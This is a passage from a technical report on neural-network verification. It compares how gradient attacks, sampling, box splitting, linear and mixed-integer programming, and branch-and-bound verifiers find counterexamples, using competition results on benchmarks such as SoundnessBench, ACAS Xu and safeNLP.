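The second goal is to classify everything else in the boxes correctly, by training on the points that PGD finds in each of the 5,000 passes through the data. Correcting the network at one point often makes it misclassify a point it had learned earlier, so each pass trains on all the points that PGD found in the last 300 passes.

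Zhou and colleagues tested both techniques on a network type with one convolutional layer, in four settings with five training runs each:

| Training | Average number of counterexamples hidden, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Full method, window of 300 | 5.8 to 10.0 |
| Window of 100 | 3.6 to 8.0 |
| Window of 10 or 1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy instead of the 0.01 target | 0 to 1.2 |

Training with a window of 1 is ordinary adversarial training, and it never produced a well-hidden counterexample. This is evidence that such counterexamples rarely arise by accident, but it is weak because these experiments force a mistake into each box, which normal training doesn't do.

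### The 206 that survived

All 260 planted points were counterexamples after training. Zhou and colleagues' final filter, which combined PGD with AutoAttack (Croce and Hein's collection of attacks), then removed 54 of them:

| Network type | Planted | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, one to three convolutional layers | 120 | 106 |
| Convolutional with average pooling | 40 | 20 |
| Fully connected | 40 | 31 |
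| Tanh or sigmoid instead of ReLU | 40 | 29 |
| Vision transformer | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 260 | 206 |

The first three rows contain the ReLU networks in this report's sense, since average pooling is an affine operation. In the 200 boxes in these rows, the attacks found 43 counterexamples and missed 157.

The counterexamples are hard to find because they are very close to correctly classified points. For two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues used PGD to estimate how far, at most, any coordinate of $x^*$ has to move for the classification to become correct. The average was 0.00026 for a network with average pooling, whose boxes are 1 wide, and 0.00073 for a transformer, whose boxes are 0.4 wide.

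The first network has 25 inputs, so a cube that extends 0.00026 from its centre along each axis fills only about $10^{-82}$ of the box, and random sampling will almost certainly miss it. The unsafe region may extend much farther in some directions, since 0.00026 is only the distance to the nearest safe point. Gradient ascent has a better chance than random sampling if slopes lead towards the counterexample from farther away, but training on the points PGD finds tends to remove such slopes.

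Step size adds to the difficulty, because in a box 1 wide, the shortest step of a 100-step APGD run is about 0.008, 15 times the width of that cube. Starting from the corners doesn't guarantee success, because in this network each coordinate of $x^*$ can be up to 0.01 from its bound, and the corner may well be safe.

Zhou and colleagues ran seven configurations of four verifiers, with 100 seconds per problem, and no configuration found more than about ten of the 206 counterexamples. These counts are converted from the percentages they report, which are averaged over networks and can be misleading here. For example, α,β-CROWN's 65% on sigmoid networks is only four counterexamples out of 11, because one of the two networks had only one left.

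Even so, these counterexamples are "hidden" only from this particular set of attacks. On one network with average pooling, α,β-CROWN found between 55.6% and 66.7% of the counterexamples, depending on the random seed. Zhou and colleagues attribute the variation to the random starts of its built-in PGD attack. A PGD search with other settings can therefore find counterexamples that five million gradient computations per box missed.

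After PGD missed counterexamples on two benchmark networks with average pooling, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT claimed to have proved properties that were false. Both relied on a software library written on the assumption that pooling windows never overlap, so its bounds were wrong when they did. If PGD had found the counterexamples, neither tool would have attempted a proof. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

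### The 2026 version of SoundnessBench

The competition's version has 60 problems on two new networks, with an average time limit of 150 seconds:

| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

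With 14 properties proved, at most 46 of the 60 can be violated, so α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all the violated properties or all but one. SuperSimple found none, so the hiding still works against a basic PGD search. But the best tools can now find counterexamples that defeat basic PGD, at least on these two networks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, which may have given their tool an advantage. Vibecheck's 39 are stronger evidence, because its developers at Stony Brook University had no part in the design.

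### How the choice of problems sets the rate

Suppose 1,000 properties are violated and PGD can refute 990 of them, a success rate of 99%. A benchmark designer who wants hard problems removes every property that PGD refutes, which leaves ten and gives PGD a success rate of 0% on that benchmark. Another designer wants problems with known answers and keeps only the properties that PGD has already refuted, so its success rate there is 100%. The rates differ even though the networks and the search are the same.

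SoundnessBench is a benchmark of the first kind. It proves that PGD can miss counterexamples even with a very large budget, but it can't show how often, because it includes only counterexamples that PGD missed.

The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf is similar. Its networks predict how to run a grid, and its properties limit how far those predictions may violate physical and operating constraints. The designers adjusted the size of the box and the limit on violations until a simple PGD search no longer found counterexamples easily. SuperSimple refuted none of the 69 problems, while the best tools refuted six. The networks also contain sigmoids and trigonometric functions, so these results are weak evidence about ReLU networks.

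CIFAR-100 has the opposite bias. Its designers removed the problems that a simple proof method could solve and deliberately kept some with adversarial examples, about 18% of the benchmark, to expose verifiers that make false claims. They could know that a problem had an adversarial example only if some method had found one, and the obvious method is an attack. SuperSimple's 33 out of 33 may therefore show only that PGD can rediscover what an earlier attack had found.

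The ACAS Xu properties have no such history. Katz and colleagues wrote them for the application before PGD became a standard tool in verification, and verifiers have since decided every problem. The rate of 38 out of 47 is therefore the cleanest of these figures, though it applies to one family of networks and about six seconds of search. The 39 violations of property 2 concern the same box and inequalities on closely related networks, so they are far from independent.

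The vision-transformer benchmark excludes every image for which PGD succeeds, and no tool in the 2026 competition refuted any of its 200 problems. α,β-CROWN proved 123, while ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, claimed to have proved all 200. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou also claimed to have proved every problem in this benchmark, and the organisers later found its results unsound. ACT may be right, but its claim is the only evidence for up to 77 of the problems, so it is unknown whether PGD missed dozens of violations there or none.

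## What finds the counterexamples that gradient ascent misses?

Complete verifiers find many of the counterexamples that gradient ascent misses. Kaulen and colleagues report that nnenum, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN each refuted all 47 violated ACAS Xu properties in the 2025 verification competition. A year later, SuperSimple's PGD search refuted 38 of the 47. A gradient reflects only the neurons active at one point. These verifiers instead compute bounds on the output over whole regions, which show where a counterexample could still lie. Bounds take more computation than gradients, so when a tool uses them also matters.

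### Splitting the box

A search from a random start has better odds in a smaller box, provided the box still contains the counterexamples. In the two-neuron network used earlier, ascent succeeds only from starts where $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1.5. Suppose the search halves the box again and again and keeps the half that contains the corner $(1,1)$:

| Box | Starts that succeed | Upper bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|
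| $[0,1] \times [0,1]$ | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| $[0.5,1] \times [0,1]$ | 25% | 2 |
| $[0.5,1] \times [0.5,1]$ | 50% | 1.5 |
| $[0.75,1] \times [0.5,1]$ | 75% | 1.25 |
| $[0.75,1] \times [0.75,1]$ | 100% | 1 |

The last column comes from interval arithmetic, which computes each neuron's range from the ranges of its inputs. The same calculation shows which halves to discard. In $[0,0.5] \times [0,1]$, the inputs add up to at most 1.5, so the first neuron outputs 0, the second outputs at least 0, and $y$ is at most −0.5. The upper bounds on $y$ for the other three discarded halves are −1, 0 and −0.25. The property allows $y = 0$, so none of the four can contain a counterexample.

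With one random start per box, this procedure needs at most nine runs and eight attempts at a proof, whereas restarts in the full box needed 23 runs for a 95% chance of finding a counterexample. Splitting helps because the proofs remove parts of the box where starts would be wasted. It doesn't improve the ascent itself. A run from $(0.6, 0.6)$ in the box $[0.5,1] \times [0.5,1]$ still decreases both coordinates and now stops at $(0.5, 0.5)$, a local maximum that the cuts created.

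The number of pieces limits the method. Halving every side of the box once gives one piece per corner, which is far too many with 30 inputs. Splitting works best with few inputs, or when the bounds can discard large pieces early.

### How Charon chooses where to cut

Charon, the verifier by Anderson and colleagues, runs PGD, attempts a proof if PGD finds no counterexample, and cuts the box in two if the proof also fails. It repeats this on each piece until it has found a counterexample or proved the property on every piece.

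When a PGD run fails, Charon uses the best point it found, $x^*$, to help choose a proof method and a cut. A learned rule makes both choices from the distance between $x^*$ and the centre of the box, the margin at $x^*$, the size of the gradient there and the box's average side length. The proof method uses either intervals or zonotopes, and it can cover the outputs with several of these shapes at once, which is slower but more precise. A small margin at $x^*$ suggests that the proof will need the extra precision.

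The cut is perpendicular to one side of the box, either the longest side or the one with the most influence on the true class's score. It lies between the centre and $x^*$. For example, if the two-neuron search ends at $(0,0)$, a cut halfway between the centre and $x^*$ divides the box at $x_1 = 0.25$. A cut through $x^*$ would run along the edge of the box without dividing it, so Charon moves such a cut slightly inwards.

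Anderson and colleagues trained the rule on 12 properties of an ACAS Xu network. To minimise total solving time, they used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next. Each property had a limit of 700 seconds, and each failure carried a penalty of 1,400 seconds.

### What the Charon experiment measures

The test set had 602 robustness problems on seven image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time per problem. The boxes came from "brightening attacks", in which every pixel above a brightness threshold may take any value from its original brightness up to the maximum, and the other pixels stay fixed. The number of inputs that can vary is therefore the number of pixels above the threshold.

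To measure the effect of counterexample search, Anderson and colleagues compared Charon with two verifiers that have no such search. Those tools couldn't handle the convolutional network, which left 585 problems:

| Tool | Properties refuted |
|---|---|
| Charon | 123 |
| Reluplex | 1 |
| ReluVal | 0 |

This is strong evidence for adding PGD to a verifier, but it isn't an ablation, which would switch off only one part of Charon. The three tools also differ in their proof methods and speed. Charon solved 16.6 times as many problems as Reluplex overall, so Reluplex would probably have refuted few properties on these networks in any case.

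The comparison also doesn't show how much splitting helps. PGD may have found most of the 123 counterexamples in the original boxes, before Charon split them. To separate the two effects, one would have to count the counterexamples found by the first PGD run.

On ACAS Xu in the 2025 competition, PyRAT, which can split the input box on small networks, and CORA, which splits both inputs and neuron states, each refuted 46 of the 47 violated properties. Both did better than SuperSimple's PGD search. This is some indirect evidence that splitting helps, though their other methods may account for part of the difference.

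### Finding the exact maximum in a linear region

Gradient steps can jump over a peak or zigzag along a ridge even when no other local maximum is in the way. Linear programming avoids both problems. Within one linear region, the input of every hidden neuron $k$ is an affine function $a_k(x)$, and so is every margin $m_j(x)$. For a violation function that is a minimum of margins, the highest point of the region solves

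$$\text{maximise } t \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \le m_j(x) \text{ for every } j, \qquad l \le x \le u,$$

$$a_k(x) \ge 0 \text{ for active neurons}, \qquad a_k(x) \le 0 \text{ for inactive ones}$$

At the solution, $t$ equals the smallest margin. For property 3 of ACAS Xu, this program has six variables and about 300 inequalities, which a standard solver handles easily. If the objective is a maximum of margins, each margin needs its own program.

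On the one-input "tent" network, where gradient ascent with steps of 0.25 never found a counterexample, solving a single linear program starting from 0 gives the peak at 0.37 and requires no step size. In the toy problem with two margins, where gradient ascent kept crossing the ridge at $u = 0$, a single linear program, again with no step size, gives the top of the ridge at $u = 0$ and $v = 1.2$.

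To search beyond one region, the method has to move on from each solution. Tong and colleagues describe two ways:

- LP Walk solves the linear program for the current region, moves slightly past the solution in the same direction to enter a new region, and repeats.
- MILP Walk, the method by Perakis and Tsiourvas, searches all the adjoining regions at once with a mixed-integer program.

From the same point, a MILP Walk move is at least as good as an LP Walk move, but it takes longer. In an earlier comparison by Tong and colleagues, LP Walk did better on networks with more inputs, layers and neurons because it could visit more regions in the same time. Their newer gradient method takes even less computation per step, and it overtakes both walks as the networks grow. All of these tests maximised the output of networks with random weights, so they measured how large an output each method found,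 not how many safety properties it refuted.

In 2018, Croce and Hein used the linear regions of ReLU classifiers for adversarial attacks. Their attack solves a convex problem within one region, then tries randomly chosen regions near the best adversarial example found so far.

These walks are still local searches. In the two-neuron network, the starting point $(0.6, 0.5)$ lies in the region where the first neuron is inactive. From there, the linear program returns $(0,0)$ at once, and neither walk finds a better point next to it. MILP Walk does escape from $(0.75, 0.75)$, where the software's gradient points the wrong way, because it examines the regions on both sides of the kink.

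A walk can become exhaustive if it visits every neighbouring region instead of only the best one. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that are meant to show that a moving system never enters a dangerous state. The condition it checks applies only where the network's output is zero, so the search finds one region on that boundary and spreads from neighbour to neighbour until it has covered a connected piece of the boundary. Following the boundary doesn't help with an ordinary safety property, because a region that crosses $g = 0$ already contains a counterexample.

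### Why a relaxation can point to a distant counterexample

Mixed-integer programming covers all the regions in one problem. It gives each hidden neuron a variable $z$ that must be 0 (inactive) or 1 (active). Suppose the neuron's input $a$ lies between $L < 0$ and $U > 0$ throughout the box. Then four inequalities make its output $h$ equal to $\max(0, a)$:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge a, \qquad h \le a - L(1 - z), \qquad h \le U z$$

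The constraints force $h = a$ when $z = 1$ and $h = 0$ when $z = 0$. A neuron that is always active or always inactive in the box needs no $z$. The solver starts with a relaxation in which $z$ can take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The relaxation allows every output the network can produce and some that it can't, so its maximum is an upper bound on $g$.

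In the two-neuron network, let $s = x_1 + x_2$. The second neuron's input is never negative, so its output is $s$. The first neuron's input runs from −1.5 to 0.5, and the relaxation lets its output reach a quarter of $s$. The output therefore satisfies

$$y \le 6 \cdot \frac{s}{4} - s - 0.5 = 0.5 s - 0.5$$

This bound rises towards $(1,1)$ everywhere in the box, including the area where the gradient of $y$ points towards $(0,0)$. The relaxation includes the first neuron even where it is inactive, because its input range includes positive values. In this example, the bound reaches 0.5 at $(1,1)$, which is the true maximum, so solving one linear program finds the counterexample.

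This rarely works as well in larger networks, because the relaxation's solution often includes neuron outputs that no real input produces. A tool can still run the network on the solution's input values to check whether they form a counterexample, or start gradient ascent from them.

The bound depends heavily on how tight the neurons' input ranges are. With a looser range of −10 to 10 for the first neuron's input, the bound would be $2s + 25$, which reaches 29. Tong and colleagues name such weak relaxations as one of the main difficulties of mixed-integer programming on ReLU networks. The alternative formulations they mention avoid this weakness but can become too large to solve.

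### Branch and bound over neuron states

If the relaxation does not settle whether a counterexample exists, the solver splits the problem by fixing one neuron as active in one branch and inactive in the other. In the two-neuron network, only the first neuron can change state. When that neuron is inactive, $y$ is at most −0.5, so the branch contains no counterexample. When it is active, $y$ is highest at $(1,1)$.

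With $k$ undecided neurons there are up to $2^k$ branches, but the solver drops a branch as soon as its upper bound is too low to allow a counterexample. The search can also stop at the first valid counterexample. If the solver rules out every branch, this proves the property. Mixed-integer programming is therefore complete in exact arithmetic, although real solvers round. Its running time is hard to predict, and α,β-CROWN uses it only for smaller networks.

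Specialised verifiers replace the general solver with faster bounds and better rules for choosing the next neuron. *PEREGRINN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) describes a verifier that relaxes each neuron by requiring only that its output be at least 0 and at least its input. It minimises the total "slack", the amount by which the outputs exceed the inputs. It then fixes the neurons' states layer by layer from the first, starting with the largest slack in each layer, because the relaxation is furthest from a real output there. If a choice leads to a contradiction, the verifier goes back and tries the opposite state.

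Khedr and colleagues tested PeregriNN on 300 robustness problems with three MNIST networks. On average it was 1.25 to 1.85 times as fast as the four other verifiers in the comparison. On the 200 easier problems, nearly 130 proofs needed fewer than 25 calls to the convex solver, although even the smallest network had 512 hidden neurons. They measured time and proofs, so their results don't show how well PeregriNN finds counterexamples.

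BaB-Attack, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses branch and bound mainly as an attack. The order of the branches matters more for an attack than for a proof, because a proof has to close every branch while an attack can stop at the first counterexample. BaB-Attack computes bounds for many branches at once on a GPU and continues with the most promising ones. It also collects near misses from attacks that need less computation and searches among neuron states similar to those the near misses produce. Zhang and colleagues report that BaB-Attack succeeded on images where existing attacks on the input had failed, and that it was faster and succeeded more often than attacks based on general mixed-integer solvers.

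A search over neuron states can help a lot on the SAT ReLU benchmark. SuperSimple's PGD search refuted 34 of the benchmark's 50 violated properties in 2026, but NeuralSAT, CORA and α,β-CROWN had each decided all 100 problems correctly in 2025. NeuralSAT takes its method directly from logic solvers. When a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, it records the conflict and avoids that combination later.

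### Sampling that narrows the box

Some searches use neither gradients nor bounds. Das and Mohalik (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, built a tool called FFN that only runs the network on sampled inputs. It picks one output score to push up or down, such as the clear-of-conflict score for property 2, and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw 150 random points from the current box (30 per input) and stop if any of them violates the property.
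2. Divide the points into a few good ones and many bad ones according to the chosen score.
3. Pick one coordinate and one good point at random, and shrink the box along that coordinate until it excludes the bad points.

FFN draws a new random seed when every side of the box is shorter than one millionth, and stops after 60 seconds. It optimises a single score rather than the violation function $g$, but it tests every sample against the whole property.

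Das and Mohalik ran FFN 100 times on each ACAS Xu problem. They list 43 problems on which more than 90 runs succeeded, and on 42 of these all 100 did. According to the competition's count, 47 ACAS Xu properties are violated. The four missing from the list are property 7, whose violation FFN found less reliably, and three cases of property 2. (Their text gives 43 violations for property 2 alone, but verifiers have since settled on 39, and the list contains 36.)

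Some of the averages over successful runs, compared with the times of the complete verifier nnenum on the same computer, are:

| Property and network | Samples | FFN (seconds) | nnenum (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, network 1_7 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.7 |
| 2, network 2_7 | 36 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| 2, network 2_9 | 2,012 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 2, network 1_2 | 35,872 | 8 | 1 |
| 2, network 1_6 | 69,740 | 19 | 29 |
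| 8, network 2_9 | 22,643 | 5 | 0.1 |

Many of these counterexamples are easy to find. The six violations of properties 3 and 4 each took one sample, so nearly every point in those boxes must be a counterexample. Another 19 problems took fewer than 150 samples on average, so FFN usually succeeded before shrinking the box at all. This fits the earlier comparison by Shriver and colleagues, where a random tester beat every gradient attack on ACAS Xu.

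Property 8 is a better test, because SuperSimple missed its violation in 2026. FFN found it in all 100 runs. If computing a gradient takes about as long as running the network, 22,643 samples take about as much computation as 113 PGD runs of 100 steps each. A PGD search with more restarts might therefore have found the counterexample too.

Shrinking the box can also remove the counterexamples. In the two-neuron network, a point near $(1,1)$ scores better than every point near $(0,0)$ only if its coordinates add up to more than 1.8, which is true in 2% of the box. With 60 samples (30 per input), there's a 30% chance none lands there. If FFN then treats only the best sample as good, as in Das and Mohalik's worked example, the box will probably shrink towards $(0,0)$. FFN never restores a discarded part within a run, so it needs new seeds for the same reason PGD needs restarts.

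### SobolBox and its 437 incorrect results

SobolBox also samples the box, but it refines the best points with L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser that estimates how the slope changes from one step to the next. It treats the network as a black box, so it presumably estimates slopes by comparing outputs at nearby points. Each estimate then takes at least one extra run of the network per input dimension, whereas backpropagation computes the whole gradient at once.

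Its results in the 2025 competition depend strongly on the number of inputs. In this table, the number of violated properties comes from α,β-CROWN, which decided every problem in these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Violated | Refuted by SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 43 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| cersyve (controllers) | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 |
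| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 647 | 215 |
| Collins RUL (aircraft maintenance) | 400 to 800 | 23 | 15 |

SobolBox's black-box sampling refuted 60 of the 66 violated properties on networks with at most six inputs, but only a third on safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs. Collins RUL seems to be an exception to this decline, but its robustness properties let only 2 to 16 of the inputs vary. SuperSimple's PGD search later refuted every violated property on safeNLP, so black-box sampling was much weaker there.

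SobolBox also reports *unsat*, meaning that no violation exists, when its search finds none. It treats the lowest and highest outputs it has found as the network's true range and checks that range for violations. Its developer describes the resulting *unsat* as "high-confidence but unsound". A proof needs a range that covers every possible output, and a sampled range may miss some. If the search on the two-neuron network found only outputs between −2 and −0.5, SobolBox would report *unsat* even though the output reaches 0.5 at $(1,1)$.

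The competition report lists 437 "incorrect results (or missing CE)" for SobolBox, where CE stands for counterexample. The label covers invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, but the other counts show that most of the 437 are false proofs. This figure comes from the scoring that allows a tolerance of 0.000001, and the changes from the zero-tolerance scoring are:

| SobolBox's answers | Zero tolerance | Small tolerance |
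|---|---|---|
| Accepted counterexamples | 317 | 317 |
| Accepted *unsat* answers | 1,122 | 740 |
| Incorrect results | 55 | 437 |

The second row falls by 382 and the third rises by 382, so at least 382 of the 437 are *unsat* answers that the second scoring rejected.

Almost all of SobolBox's wrong answers must come from safeNLP. The zero-tolerance scoring accepted 795 of its *unsat* answers on that benchmark. But α,β-CROWN refuted 647 of the 1,080 properties, so at most 433 can hold and at least 362 of SobolBox's answers were wrong. None of the other six tools proved more than 433 properties. SobolBox's total score drops by 64.3 points between the two scorings, close to the 64.4 points it had earned on safeNLP.

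Every tool has the same number of accepted counterexamples in both scorings, so the tolerance seems to have affected only whether a counterexample could overrule another tool's *unsat*. The counts don't show what was wrong with the other 55 answers, 21 of which were on safeNLP.

NNV has a smaller version of the same problem. It reported *unsat* for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of them, so at least 19 of NNV's answers were wrong. The small-tolerance scoring lists exactly 19 incorrect results for NNV. The wrong answers may have come from one of NNV's methods that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

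### Cost, number of inputs and order

| Method | Main cost | Where it works well | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with restarts | One gradient per step | Thousands of inputs | No proof |
| Sampling (FFN, SobolBox) | One network run per sample | About five inputs | No proof |
| LP Walk | One linear program per region | Small networks | Exact maximum of each region visited |
| Box splitting with proofs | One search and one proof attempt per piece | Few inputs | Proof, if it covers every piece |
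| Branch and bound over neuron states | One set of bounds per branch | Many inputs, few undecided neurons | Proof, if it closes every branch |
| Mixed-integer programming | Up to $2^k$ branches for $k$ undecided neurons | Small networks | Proof, apart from rounding |

Most verifiers begin with the methods that take the least computation. PeregriNN evaluates random points from the allowed inputs before searching over neuron states. NNV also starts with samples. If none is a counterexample, it computes an approximate set of outputs, and tries more precise methods only if that set is too large to prove the property. SuperSimple and Charon start with PGD.

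α,β-CROWN does too by default, but not in the ACAS Xu configuration that MathWorks documents. Attempting a proof first makes sense when the attack is large and most properties hold. In the competition's ACAS Xu set, 139 of the 186 properties hold, and every one that the bounds prove at once saves a PGD search with 10,000 restarts. Agate avoids the choice by running both in parallel, at the price of dividing the computer between them.
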